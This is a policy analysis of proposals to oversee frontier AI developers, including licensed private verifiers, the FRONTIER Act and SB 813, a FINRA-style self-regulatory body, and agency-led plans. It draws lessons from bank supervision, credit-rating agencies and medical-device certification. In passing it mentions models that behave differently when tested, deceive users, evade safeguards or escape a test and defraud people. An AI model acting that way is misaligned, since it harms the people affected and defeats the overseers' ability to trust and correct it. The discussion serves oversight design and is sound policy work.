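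On 8 March 2023 SVB announced that it had sold securities and planned to raise capital. Depositors withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and managers expected them to withdraw another $100 billion the day after. California's banking regulator closed the bank on 10 March. The 90-day deadline would have been far too slow even if SVB's capital ratio had triggered it that week.

Some critics think the supervisors concentrated on the wrong things. A witness before the House Oversight Committee (2023) called them "plenty assertive" about compliance processes but not about the risks that sank SVB. Kupiec (2023), an economist, told the Senate that their warnings never addressed the danger from the bank's funding and interest-rate losses. The open findings partly support this. About a dozen concerned computer systems and data security. Only one concerned interest-rate risk, and it was about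 the bank's modeling. A rule requiring supervisors to act on every overdue finding would have produced more action, but much of it would have had little to do with the run.

### Is there a capital ratio for AI?

A capital ratio works as a trigger because every bank calculates it under the same rules and examiners can check it. It also directly affects who would pay if the bank failed, and a bank that falls short knows what it must do to recover. No measure of a frontier model has all these qualities.

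Training computation is easy to count and known before release, which makes it useful for deciding which developers a law covers. But it only roughly predicts what a model can do, since better training methods get more ability from the same computation. Counts of harmful incidents measure danger more directly, but they would lag behind it even further than bank capital lags behind a bank's problems. Regulators could also measure how long experts need to break a model's safeguards, but that time might drop suddenly if someone found a new technique.

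Tests of dangerous capabilities are the most promising candidate for a fixed threshold. But their results depend on how hard the testers try to draw out those capabilities, which tools they give the model and whether it behaves normally when tested. Developers choose their own tests, so they could avoid a mandatory delay by testing less thoroughly, much as banks kept their capital ratios up by recognizing losses late.

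Suppose the law required a delay whenever a model doubled volunteers' scores on the biological planning test described earlier. The test's groups are so small that a few unusually able volunteers could decide the result. Regulators would also have to choose between a low threshold that held back some harmless models and a high one that let some dangerous models through. GAO could check its banking indicators against hundreds of failures, but nobody yet has a similar record for checking AI test scores.

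The rules on delay could be useful even without a reliable numerical threshold. Once an official had judged a model dangerous, the law could require anyone who wanted to delay action to give written reasons, get a second agency's agreement and decide again by a fixed date. The deadline would have to be much shorter than 90 days, because a developer could release the model in the meantime.

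## Private verifiers licensed by government

A banking-style deadline for AI would start only after someone had judged a model dangerous. Several proposals would leave much of that judgment to government-licensed private firms that compete for developers' business. The idea comes largely from Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who first published it in December 2019.

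### Regulatory markets

Hadfield and Clark (2023), in *Regulatory Markets*, argue that governments cannot turn their aims into technical requirements fast enough to keep up with AI, so they leave the details to standards bodies in which industry has great influence. But many of those details are choices about values, such as how much risk to accept in return for greater efficiency, and voters cannot hold a standards body to account for them. Hadfield and Clark would divide the work in five steps:

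1. The government decides what outcome it wants. This can be a number, such as the share of fraudulent transactions that a bank's software approves, or a principle, such as a reasonably low rate of accidents among self-driving cars.
2. Private regulators apply for licences and show that their methods achieve the outcome. The government licenses several of them.
3. Each company that the law covers must buy oversight from one of these regulators, but it can choose which one and switch later.
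4. The private regulator writes detailed requirements, monitors the company and penalizes violations. A regulator of banks might build software that continually samples their transactions.
5. The government audits the private regulators against the outcome and can withdraw their licences.

Compulsory purchase guarantees the private regulators an income, which should attract investment in testing methods that a public agency would not develop. Competition gives them a reason to make oversight cheaper and less disruptive. However, Clark and Hadfield's earlier version, *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), specifies that private regulators should not compete on how well they achieve public goals. The government has to hold them all to the same minimum standard, because otherwise the cheapest regulator could be the one that achieves least.

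A government can judge private regulators by their results when failures are common enough to count. It could compare two regulators of self-driving cars by their clients' accident rates, but catastrophes caused by AI would be too rare for such a comparison. Suppose a careless regulator's clients together had a 2 percent chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and a careful regulator's clients had a 0.2 percent chance. The chance of seeing no catastrophe in five years would be about 90 percent for the careless regulator and 99 percent for the careful one. For frontier AI, the government would therefore have to judge the regulators' methods, which requires some of the technical knowledge it hoped the regulators would supply.

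### Certification in exchange for legal protection

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) draws heavily on Hadfield and Clark but makes participation in the market voluntary. Ball was then a fellow at Fathom, which has promoted several of the bills described below.

Ball would encourage developers to join by protecting them from lawsuits. If a criminal uses a model to hurt people, the victims may sue the developer under tort law, and a judge or jury may have to decide whether the developer took reasonable care. Ball considers this a poor way to regulate a technology with so many uses. Fraud victims cannot sue the telephone company whose lines the fraudster used. A single verdict from people with no expertise in AI could also set the standard for the whole industry.

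Under Ball's plan, a government commission would license private bodies to write safety standards and audit developers against them once a year. A certified developer would be immune from tort claims over other people's misuse of its models. It would remain liable for harm from its own use of a model, for example if a model escaped from a test and began defrauding people. Civil rights and consumer protection laws would still apply in full.

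A developer would lose the protection if it acted recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence, and its verifier could withdraw the protection if the developer stopped meeting the standards. The commission could also revoke the verifier's licence, and then every developer it had certified would lose protection. This rule is meant to stop developers from choosing the most lenient verifier, since one client's disaster could expose all the others to lawsuits. Nuclear utilities had a similar reason to watch one another after Three Mile Island.

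But there are so few frontier developers that a single verifier might certify half the industry. A commission might hesitate to revoke that verifier's licence over one company's failure, because doing so would strip several companies of protection. Revocation would also probably come after the harm had occurred.

The immunity would leave some victims worse off, because they could sue only the person who misused the model, who might be unknown or have no money. Ball offers weaker protections, such as limiting the immunity to incidents that cause less than $500 million in damage, or having courts presume that a certified developer took reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, warns in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) that a badly designed system of outside assessment could protect AI companies more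 than people.

### From SB 813 to the FRONTIER Act

California's SB 813, introduced in February 2025, was the first prominent attempt to put the idea into law. Early versions could have protected certified developers in civil lawsuits, according to LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813*. The bill stalled that year. Fathom co-founder Andrew Freedman said a revised version would change the type of legal protection, Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) reported.

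The law that the governor signed on 9 September 2026 offers very little legal protection. It lets a court treat an audit as "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a claim that an AI system caused harm, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). By January 2028 a state agency must set criteria for recognizing verifiers and procedures for suspending them, but no developer has to hire one. The state also sets no safety outcome for verifiers to achieve, so little remains of the regulatory market except the licence. The law partly answers Thomas's complaint that earlier versions gave companies no direct role, because the agency must now consult working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies.

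Two other US states have taken smaller steps. Fathom (2026) reports that Virginia ordered a legislative commission to study licensed verifiers and that Connecticut's legislature passed a bill with a voluntary pilot program.

The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a discussion draft in Congress from June 2026, would have required developers with more than $500 million in revenue to hire a licensed verifier, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, then introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. Obernolte's office (2026), in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, presented it as a single national standard to replace a patchwork of state rules.

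The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require an annual outside audit of each large developer's compliance with its own safety framework. Large developers that had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development over the previous three years would also need a licensed verifier to continually assess whether the framework was good enough. The verifier could demand unredacted records and staff interviews, and its work would cover models the company used only internally.

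The verifier would decide whether a developer had reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level, which the bill defines as one where a model's expected benefits outweigh the risk. Hadfield and Clark wanted elected governments to make such choices, but the bill would leave many of them to a private firm, within minimum requirements set by a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. A critic on the forum LessWrong pointed out, in *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*, that the bill establishes this official's position in only one line of its definitions. The bill was still in committee in early September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*.

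| Scheme | Must developers hire a verifier? | What does certification or an audit bring them? | What must the verifier tell the government? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball's proposal | No | Immunity from tort claims over others' misuse | Ball sets no duty to report findings |
| SB 813, as signed | No | Evidence they can use in court | Its methods, and changes in its funding and governance, once a year |
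| June 2026 draft | Yes, above $500 million in revenue | Compliance with the law | The results of its audits; it may also refer violations to attorneys general |
| FRONTIER Act | Yes, if they are very large | Compliance with the law | Its findings at least every six months, and any imminent catastrophic risk within 72 hours |

### The checked party pays the checker

The main objection to all these schemes is an argument with four premises:

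1. The developer chooses its verifier and pays it.
2. Developers prefer an easy review to a hard one.
3. Lenient verifiers therefore win customers, and strict ones must relax their standards or lose business.
4. The government cannot tell a lenient review from a strict one until something goes wrong.

If all four are true, competition lowers safety standards, and the government's licence makes the results look more trustworthy than they are.

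The first premise is true of both SB 813 and the FRONTIER Act. SB 813 forbids fees that depend on a verifier's conclusions, and the FRONTIER Act has the same rule for compliance auditors. But a developer that disliked one report could still hire a different firm for the next. A verifier may also depend on a developer for more than fees. METR, an independent evaluator, used about $400,000 in free computing credits from OpenAI when it investigated an OpenAI incident involving the software platform Hugging Face, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, on the California State Senate's site.

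The second premise is less certain. Ball expects developers to value a respected certificate because they want to sell to banks, hospitals and other cautious customers. A Foundation for American Innovation article defending the FRONTIER Act argues that no developer would want a verifier that charged more or was known to be slow or incompetent. That is plausible, but a fast, competent and cheap verifier can still be lenient. According to the article, the threat of losing their licence would keep verifiers rigorous.

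Credit-rating agencies are a good test of the third premise. Until about 1970, investors paid the agencies to rate bonds. Moody's then began charging the companies that issued the bonds, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) did the same in 1974. The economists John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's while only Moody's charged issuers. After S&P began charging issuers too, its ratings rose to match Moody's, and the increase was concentrated among bonds that would bring higher fees or had weaker credit.

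The conflict became far more costly when banks began packaging risky mortgages into securities. A bank could ask several agencies how they would rate a deal and hire the one offering the best rating. Eric Kolchinsky, a former Moody's manager, told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that managers understood they could lose their jobs if they lost market share. In 2006 Moody's gave its top rating to about 30 mortgage securities every working day, and it later downgraded 83 percent of them. Bad models and an unexpected nationwide fall in house prices also contributed to the failed ratings.

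The agencies' record supports the fourth premise too. They held a federal designation that made their ratings count under financial regulations, but the SEC did not withdraw it from any of the big agencies as their standards fell. A 2006 law gave the SEC more power over the agencies but barred it from regulating the substance of their ratings.

European medical-device certification failed in a different way. A manufacturer hires a "notified body", a private organization that a government has authorized to check devices or the factories that make them. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) hired the German firm TÜV Rheinland to certify its quality system for breast implants. Between 1998 and 2008 TÜV visited eight times, always with advance notice, and never examined the company's purchasing records or tested the implants. PIP was filling many of them with cheap industrial silicone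 and hiding the evidence before each visit. French government inspectors found the fraud in March 2010, after surgeons had reported unusual numbers of ruptures. Hundreds of thousands of women had received PIP implants.

PIP deceived TÜV, and there is little evidence that TÜV was lenient to keep a customer. The case more directly shows that a verifier who sees only what a company prepares can miss deliberate deception. The EU later required notified bodies to make unannounced visits. But commercial pressure did exist elsewhere in the system. In 2012 undercover reporters from the *BMJ* and the *Daily Telegraph* invented a hip implant with the same flaws as one withdrawn from the market, and found a notified body ready to approve it.

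### Changing who chooses and who pays

The best evidence on how to fix the problem comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. In a two-year experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan studied 473 plants. They left 240 under the old system. For the other 233, they assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and sent engineers to repeat some of the auditors' measurements. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate readings.

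Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, but independent measurements showed that 59 percent did. Auditors in the new system were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit. The plants they audited also reduced their pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations on average, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest plants.

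The researchers changed several things at once, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from random assignment. The repeat measurements may have mattered as much, and they would be harder to copy for AI, where results depend on how hard the testers push the model. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reports doubts about the evaluators' science as well as their independence. Still, a government laboratory could repeat a random sample of each verifier's tests, which would at least reveal a firm that consistently found less than others.

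The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a similar change for AI. A federal clearinghouse would accredit auditors against minimum standards, collect fees from AI companies and assign an auditor to each audit. The proposal argues that recent Supreme Court decisions, including *Trump v. Slaughter*, have weakened independent agencies, so Congress should give these agencies a role in overseeing private auditors instead of leaving technical judgments to agency staff.

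The clearinghouse would address the objection's first premise, because auditors could no longer attract customers by being lenient. But joining the fee system would be voluntary, and the companies with the most to hide would have the least reason to join. A president who could control an agency's safety findings could probably also influence a federal clearinghouse's choice of auditors, though assigning them by lottery would make that harder. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that an independent nonprofit run a pooled fund for assessors, partly to avoid the antitrust problems that arise when competitors pool money.

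Congress has considered assigning private verifiers to companies before. In 2010 the Senate voted to create a board that would choose which credit rating agency rated each complex security. The final law required a study instead and left the decision to the SEC, which never set up the board. Issuers still choose and pay their rating agencies.

A second remedy is to make leniency risky for the verifier. Under the FRONTIER Act, the government must revoke a verifier's licence if the models it assessed turn out not to be acceptably safe. The verifier can keep its licence if it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate correction that the developer failed to make. This gives verifiers a strong reason to report problems in writing, but it could also encourage them to list every conceivable weakness, which would make the serious ones harder to spot. Somebody also has to check the verifiers.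 The White House's 2026 accord with AI companies also promises independent auditors, and Desai (2026) asked in *Schellman CEO* who would audit them, though Desai's firm sells such services.

Courts could also make negligent verifiers pay victims. In 2021, 11 years after inspectors found the fraud, a Paris appeals court found that TÜV had been negligent toward women with PIP implants. But heavy liability can drive verifiers away. In July 2010 Congress exposed rating agencies to greater liability for ratings quoted in offering documents for securities. The agencies refused to let issuers quote their ratings, and sales of new asset-backed securities stalled until the SEC waived the requirement to include them. The June 2026 draft instead made verifiers immune from claims for losses caused by models they had audited. Liability up to a fixed amount, backed by compulsory insurance, would give verifiers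 a reason to be careful without making the work uninsurable.

### When must a verifier tell the government?

Even an honest verifier can leave the government uninformed. SB 813 requires an annual report on a verifier's methods but not on its findings. The FRONTIER Act requires the verifier to send each assessment to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer cannot negotiate over the wording before officials see it. According to the bill's *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), a verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer it to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model for up to 45 days on a preliminary finding, and for 90 days at a time after a full one.

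In the case of the biological test three weeks before a release, a referral could reach the Secretary in time, but only if the verifier learned of the result. The developer must report a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours. That term covers events such as stolen model weights, actual harm and loss of control, but not a worrying test result. The verifier has a right to see the result if it asks, but it would have to know about the test in order to ask.

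The verifier would then have to decide whether the risk was imminent. The bill defines an imminent risk as one that is "present or impending", which gives little guidance on a result this uncertain. A verifier that reported an imminent risk could cost its client months of sales and lose the contract. If it called the risk serious but not imminent, it could wait for its next regular report, perhaps months after the release. A narrower duty would leave less room for such delay. It could require the verifier to report, within a day or two, any result that crossed the developer's own published threshold, and government officials would decide how urgent it was.

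## The proposal for a frontier AI regulator modelled on FINRA

Developers cannot shop around for a lenient verifier if the law requires them all to use the same one. US law already requires nearly all stockbrokers to belong to a single private regulator, FINRA. A proposal to regulate frontier AI in the same way appeared in a law student's article in April 2026 and had reached the White House chief of staff by July.

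### How the idea reached the White House

On 29 April, Mark Thomas, then a student at Harvard Law School, proposed that Congress require the leading developers to join a self-regulatory organization. The Frontier Model Forum would serve as that organization, and a new federal agency would supervise it. Thomas thought licensed verifiers would duplicate work, because the government could confirm their results only by running its own tests. In a post about the article, *Adapting financial regulation's institutional model*, Thomas asked for suggestions because many details were "still unspecified".

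On 25 June, Google adopted the idea in *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026), which links to Thomas's article and proposes a "frontier AI regulatory organization", or FARO. Its first duties would be modest. Before releasing a materially new model, a developer would attest to the FARO that it had followed its own published safety framework. Outside auditors would check this once a year, using a standard set of documents. The developer could respond to the auditors' findings and plan corrections before they finished their report, which would go to the FARO in confidence. Once the FARO had common safety standards, models would be audited against them. In *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance*, Walker (2026), Google's president of global affairs, described the audits as voluntary.

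On 14 July Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, proposed a body that would test frontier models. At first, developers would voluntarily share their models "up to 30 days before release". The body would test for dangerous abilities in areas such as hacking and biology, and for signs that a model deceives people or evades its safeguards. Government agencies and national laboratories would help with national security tests. Once the process had proved "effective and robust", a model would have to pass the tests before its developer could release it in the United States. The body would also be able to coordinate a slowdown among developers if the danger became serious enough. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), Hassabis hoped to have the body running before the end of the year.

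The words "up to" weaken the first phase, because a developer could hand over a model three days before release and still be taking part. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) reported the period as "at least 30 days", but Hassabis set a maximum. Hassabis also doesn't specify who would decide that the process had proved effective, or by when. Kahn reports that Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, said the plan needed "a clear and precise roadmap" to compulsory testing. NERC's standards for the power grid became binding only after the 2003 blackout, which supports Bengio's point. Even voluntary measures can meet strong resistance. According to *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026), a planned executive order that disclaimed any mandatory authority fell through in May after "a few last-minute calls".

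Days after Hassabis's essay, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an independent AI regulator that would report to the SEC. According to the article, which Claims Journal (2026) carried, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles was reviewing the plan and President Trump had not yet seen it. The plan would give AI companies and Wall Street firms, which feared AI-assisted hacking, a larger role in setting safety standards. Bloomberg could not establish what tests the regulator would require, who would pay for it or how the SEC would be involved.

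The plan suited an administration that wanted some control over frontier models without a new bureaucracy. The Star's *No new bureaucracy to police AI products in the US, Hassett says* (2026) reported that in May the administration's chief economic adviser, Kevin Hassett, had ruled out a large agency to approve AI models. In June the administration had improvised by using export controls against Anthropic's models, and the industry had complained. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Elon Musk all praised Hassabis's proposal. The federal plan later stalled, but it had made an AI version of FINRA a serious option.

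| | Google | Hassabis | Bessent plan, as reported | Thomas, July version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which developers does it cover? | Those with models trained on 10²⁶ operations, until a capability test replaces that line | Those whose models reach set scores on benchmarks | Not known | Those with models trained on 10²⁶ operations, until a capability test replaces that line |
| Who supervises? | Commerce, Treasury, Energy or another agency | The federal government; no agency named | The SEC | A new agency within Commerce, built from part of CAISI |
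| What happens before release? | The developer attests that it followed its own framework | Voluntary tests, later compulsory | Some form of safety vetting | Compulsory tests, which also apply to internal use |
| Who pays? | Industry | Mostly industry | Not known | Computing providers, through a levy |

### Who would join, govern and pay

Thomas published the most detailed design on 30 July. It would cover any organization that maintains a model trained with at least 10²⁶ operations (individual calculations). By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each fragment of text. A model with 500 billion parameters would reach the threshold after about 33 trillion fragments.

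Computation is only a rough guide to ability, so Thomas would have the supervising agency update the threshold and eventually replace it with a capability test. The SRO could only advise, because otherwise its members would decide which of their competitors had to follow the rules and which could vote on those rules. Hassabis would leave the benchmarks to the standards body, which carries the same risk.

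Thomas would also let the agency designate individual companies, but mainly to catch those "plainly structured to evade the rules". A company that reached the frontier with less computation through better training methods would not be evading the rules and could stay outside. The agency could close this gap by designating any company whose model matched the members' models in tests.

In April, Thomas wanted every member to have a seat on the board. With a dozen members, an independent majority would have required a board of at least 25. Under the July design, members elect a smaller number of industry governors, and independent governors outnumber them by two or three. Governors serve staggered terms of more than four years, and only the board can remove them. Hassabis would fill many of the seats with winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. Since the staff would do the technical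 work, Thomas would prefer people with political judgment and experience of challenging managers, more like activist investors than eminent academics.

A new governor would need majority support from both the industry governors and the independent ones. Thomas intends this rule to select independents whom the industry respects, but it also lets the industry keep out anyone it fears. On a board with seven industry governors and nine independents, four industry votes would be enough to block a candidate. The supervising agency could veto a candidate but could not impose one. A safer rule would let the independents fill a vacancy alone if the two groups failed to agree within a few months.

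To recruit engineers at about $1 million a year each, the SRO would need far more money than CAISI has. Thomas proposes charging companies that sell computing power a percentage of what customers spend on it, within limits set by law. The companies would pass this cost on to their customers. If that spending came to $400 billion a year, a levy of 0.1 percent would raise $400 million, 40 times CAISI's budget. No single developer could threaten to withhold its contribution. The objection in the Council on Foreign Relations article would still apply, because much of the money used to define what "safe" means would come from AI companies.

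### Rules, examinations and penalties

An SRO's members might write just enough rules to satisfy the law. To address this, Thomas would let the supervising agency demand a rule on a particular subject, as FERC can with the power grid's SRO. Like the SEC, the agency could also write the rule itself. Thomas would allow this if the SRO missed a legal deadline or responded inadequately. To stop a politically motivated agency from taking over, Thomas would limit the subjects on which it could edit rules, require it to give reasons and let courts settle disputes.

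Approval could still be slow. In April, Thomas expected minor changes, such as new test benchmarks, to take effect at once, with the agency able to suspend them afterwards. In July, Thomas wrote that the Constitution requires the agency to approve every new rule. Hassabis wants to update the tests about every three months. If the agency took 240 days, as the SEC may over a FINRA rule, a new test would be two updates out of date before it took effect. The agency could instead approve a general rule about biological testing and let the SRO's staff change the questions, though a court might ask how much the staff were deciding themselves.

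Examiners would audit a developer's work from the choice of training data to monitoring after release. They would be separate from the staff who design the tests. A model would have to pass safety tests even if only the developer's employees were going to use it. This requirement would close a gap in Hassabis's plan, which counts its 30 days back from release. By then, employees may already have been using the model for months.

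If a developer disputed a finding, the SRO would first try to negotiate a remedy and would issue a formal ruling only as a last resort. The developer could appeal the ruling to the SRO's board, then the agency and then a federal court. The SRO would normally impose lighter measures, such as extra tests or closer monitoring, while the agency would handle large fines and the suspension of released models. Thomas expects this division to develop by itself, because both bodies would have limited staff and budgets. But when two bodies can act on the same problem, each may assume the other is dealing with it. A law could prevent this by naming the body that must act first and the date on which the other must take over.

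Each developer would also appoint safety officers. Together, the officers would form a committee that could warn the SRO's board directly about new dangers, as technical experts from power companies can warn NERC's board. The SRO could license the officers who sign off on safety tests. A licence would give an officer something to lose by approving a bad test and a credential to take to another employer, although it would not make it easy to defy whoever sets the officer's salary. Boeing's engineers had neither when they worried about reporting problems to the FAA.

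Most of this, including an exemption from antitrust law, requires an act of Congress. *Governing AI Without Agencies* identifies antitrust law as the central legal limit on industry self-regulation. Thomas suggests that in the meantime the president could use the Defense Production Act to sponsor a voluntary agreement among developers that would be exempt from antitrust liability. Federal agencies could then refuse to buy models that did not meet the group's standards.

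### The biological test under an AI SRO

Thomas's April article includes an example close to the hypothetical biological test. In it, a model scores above a threshold on the SRO's biological benchmark, so the developer must submit further test results before release. If those are inadequate, the developer must add safeguards or withhold the model. If the developer releases the model anyway, the SRO can suspend it and fine the developer. The agency can sue if the SRO does nothing.

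In the hypothetical case, however, the worrying result comes from the developer's own experiment with volunteers, three weeks before release. Thomas's July design resolves only some of the questions this raises.

| Stage | What Thomas specifies | What Thomas leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The developer gets the result | Examiners can audit its testing, and safety officers can warn the SRO's board | Whether the developer must report the result, and how soon |
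| The SRO tests the model | The model must pass before release or internal use | How long testing may take, and whether employees must stop using a model if new evidence casts doubt on an earlier pass |
| The developer disputes a failure | Negotiation, a formal ruling and three levels of appeal | Deadlines, and whether the developer must withhold the model in the meantime |
| The state acts | The agency can suspend a released model and impose fines | When the SRO must tell the agency, and who can order a delay before release |

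The outcome in this case depends mostly on whether the developer can release the model during a dispute. The developer can reasonably argue that the groups of volunteers were small, and three levels of appeal would take far longer than three weeks. If the law barred the release of any model without a current pass, delay would favor the SRO and give the developer reason to settle quickly. If a disputed failure did not count until the appeals were over, the developer could release the model on schedule. Thomas's requirement that models pass before release suggests the stricter rule, but a court might object if a private body could keep a product off the market for months before a public official reviewed its decision.

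The Cato Institute essay criticizing SROs suggests that Congress set fixed deadlines for the agency's review and decide in advance whether a developer may release a model under temporary safeguards during an appeal. In this case, the developer might sell the model to vetted laboratories but not to the public. That would be a sensible compromise when a result is doubtful, as long as the agency could refuse it when the danger is clearer.

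The essay also proposes replacing the single SRO with several specialized bodies, each under an existing agency. The Department of Health and Human Services would supervise the biology body, so officials who understand pathogens would see the result. But a model good at both biology and hacking would need approval from two bodies, and a tendency to deceive users might fall under neither. A similar gap made FINRA's examiners hesitate over Allen Stanford's fraud.

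Google's plan would do little in this case. The developer could add the safeguards that its own framework requires, sign the attestation and release the model on time. An auditor might not review the decision for months. Google wants developers to give the government early access to models with sensitive abilities, but through a separate program. In the first phase of Hassabis's plan, the standards body could already have had the model for up to nine days when the result came in. It could repeat the experiment and advise a delay, but the developer could ignore the advice.

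A compulsory SRO would improve on the present arrangement by testing the competitor's model too, so if both models failed, neither developer would lose customers to the other by waiting. But the government might still not know about a serious result, as with INPO's findings about Peach Bottom, so Thomas's SRO would need a duty to report one to its supervisor within a day or two.

### Would the largest developers control it?

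Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader...*, accepts that an SRO could be one part of AI regulation but warns against a system that locks in a few established companies and their investors at the public's expense. Wilkins (2026), in *Fear Itself*, wants public authority over AI and a role for workers and civil society. Both wrote for the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank. Wheeler, at the Brookings Institution, stresses in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation* that developers' decisions must serve the public interest.

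Kahn reports evidence that FINRA can be too lenient. The consulting firm SLCG found that in the first year FINRA could label high-risk brokerages as "restricted", it labelled none, although at least 13 seemed to deserve it. Brad Bennett, a former head of enforcement at FINRA, has said that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay an occasional fine than to comply. A fine that fails to deter a brokerage would be trivial for a frontier developer, so an AI regulator would depend much more on its power to delay a release.

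Thomas replies that the public and the supervising agency could watch a dozen AI developers much more closely than the SEC can watch thousands of brokers. Thomas also expects members to want strict enforcement against one another, since each rule costs some companies more than others. That is plausible when a rule hurts only one member, but members share an interest in weakening a rule that costs all of them money.

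Thomas mentions a scandal that illustrates the problem. In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz reported that dealers in 70 of 100 heavily traded Nasdaq stocks almost never quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar. This kept the gap between their buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more, at investors' expense. The dealers were competitors who belonged to FINRA's predecessor, which was supposed to police them. The SEC later required more diverse boards. AI developers could likewise share an interest in short tests or a high threshold for what counts as biologically dangerous.

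Thomas argues that compliance costs would give established companies little advantage, because such costs hardly matter to anyone who can spend billions of dollars training a model. This is probably right about costs, but rules can also favour incumbents by assuming that every company works as they do. For example, a rule might require safeguards that only a company running the model on its own computers can maintain. Thomas relies on public comment and the supervising agency to catch such rules before they take effect.

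An SRO could also narrow what the government regulates. Tech Policy Press' *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm* observes that Google is helping to define what counts as an AI problem. Thomas's SRO would deal only with catastrophic risks, leaving job losses and copyright to others. A specialist body needs a limited task, and the limit would be harmless if other laws continued to cover the rest. However, Thomas's political case for the SRO is that it could win over people who want Congress to override the states' AI laws. If Congress created the SRO in exchange for overriding those laws broadly, the SRO could replace some of the wider regulation that Steele wants to keep.

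### China and open models

On 17 July the Chinese company Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, a model that rivalled more expensive ones from OpenAI and Anthropic. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises Trump on technology, called it "concerning" and blamed the United States for "tying itself in knots", partly through efforts to require government approval of models. But Sacks saw merit in Hassabis's plan and preferred it to direct government regulation, according to Kahn.

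A fixed testing period would delay each release but need not make releases less frequent. If a developer finished a model every four months and each one waited 30 days, customers would get every model a month late, but releases would still be four months apart as long as the developer kept working on the next model during the tests. Chinese companies would have to pass the same tests to sell in the United States. In a coordinated slowdown, however, American developers would fall further behind each month unless their Chinese competitors slowed down too. Hassabis hopes that other countries will eventually agree on shared standards, but the American body could not compel a Chinese developer to pause. Kahn adds that it would have no authority over a model that a foreign government built for its own military.

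Thomas would deny foreign companies votes and board seats, partly because their staff could not get the security clearances needed for sensitive tests. Cloud companies and resellers could offer a foreign model to Americans only after the SRO certified the US version. For models whose weights anyone can download, the supervising agency would keep a register of approved versions and pay for the first round of tests. A business that used such a model would have to attest, under penalty, that it had not weakened the safeguards or made the model more dangerous.

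Smaller and open-source developers already fear that a separate White House testing framework will entrench closed models, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026). Officials had discussed that framework with only a handful of companies. Hassabis would give open-source representatives seats on the board. Thomas would leave companies that deploy open models out of the SRO, but the agency, rather than their closed-model competitors, would write their rules. The agency would still need to consult these companies, since it would probably get most of its technical advice from the SRO.

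Neither plan can do much about individuals who download a model. Thomas acknowledges this and argues that businesses account for most use and much of the risk. For biological weapons, though, one person with a downloaded model could be enough. Hassabis told Axios that open models could have dangerous biological and nuclear abilities within 18 months. If so, tests of the leading closed models could still give governments warning of what downloadable models might soon be able to do.

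### Could an agency have the same advantages?

Thomas concedes that Congress could in theory give a government agency everything that makes an SRO attractive: the authority to pay high salaries, collect fees from industry, skip some of the usual rulemaking steps and put industry experts on its technical committees. But Thomas argues that Congress has repeatedly given this combination to SROs and never to a direct regulator.

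Congress already lets the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, the federal agency that supervises national banks, fund itself with fees from those banks and set its own pay scale. Its salaries are far below $1 million, however, and it must usually follow the ordinary procedures for making rules. Salaries are probably the harder problem for an AI agency. Two hundred engineers at Thomas's figure would cost $200 million a year, which the proposed levy could cover whether they worked for a private body or the government. But for a government agency, members of Congress would have to approve civil service salaries several times their own.

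## Proposals that leave the decision with a government agency

Congress could also use private experts only as testers and let a public agency decide whether to stop a model. Anthropic and OpenAI published federal plans along these lines in June 2026, and members of both houses of Congress have drafted bills. The plans differ widely in how much power they would give the agency.

### Anthropic: blocking powers tied to outside findings

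Amodei set out Anthropic's approach in the essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*. According to a summary from Fudan University, he wants rules modelled on aviation safety, with compulsory tests and outside audits for models above a computation threshold. The government could block models that posed unacceptable risks.

Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) would cover developers that use more than 10²⁵ operations to train a model and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The computation threshold is a tenth of the one in Thomas's plan for an SRO, so it would cover more models, while the financial tests would exempt small companies.

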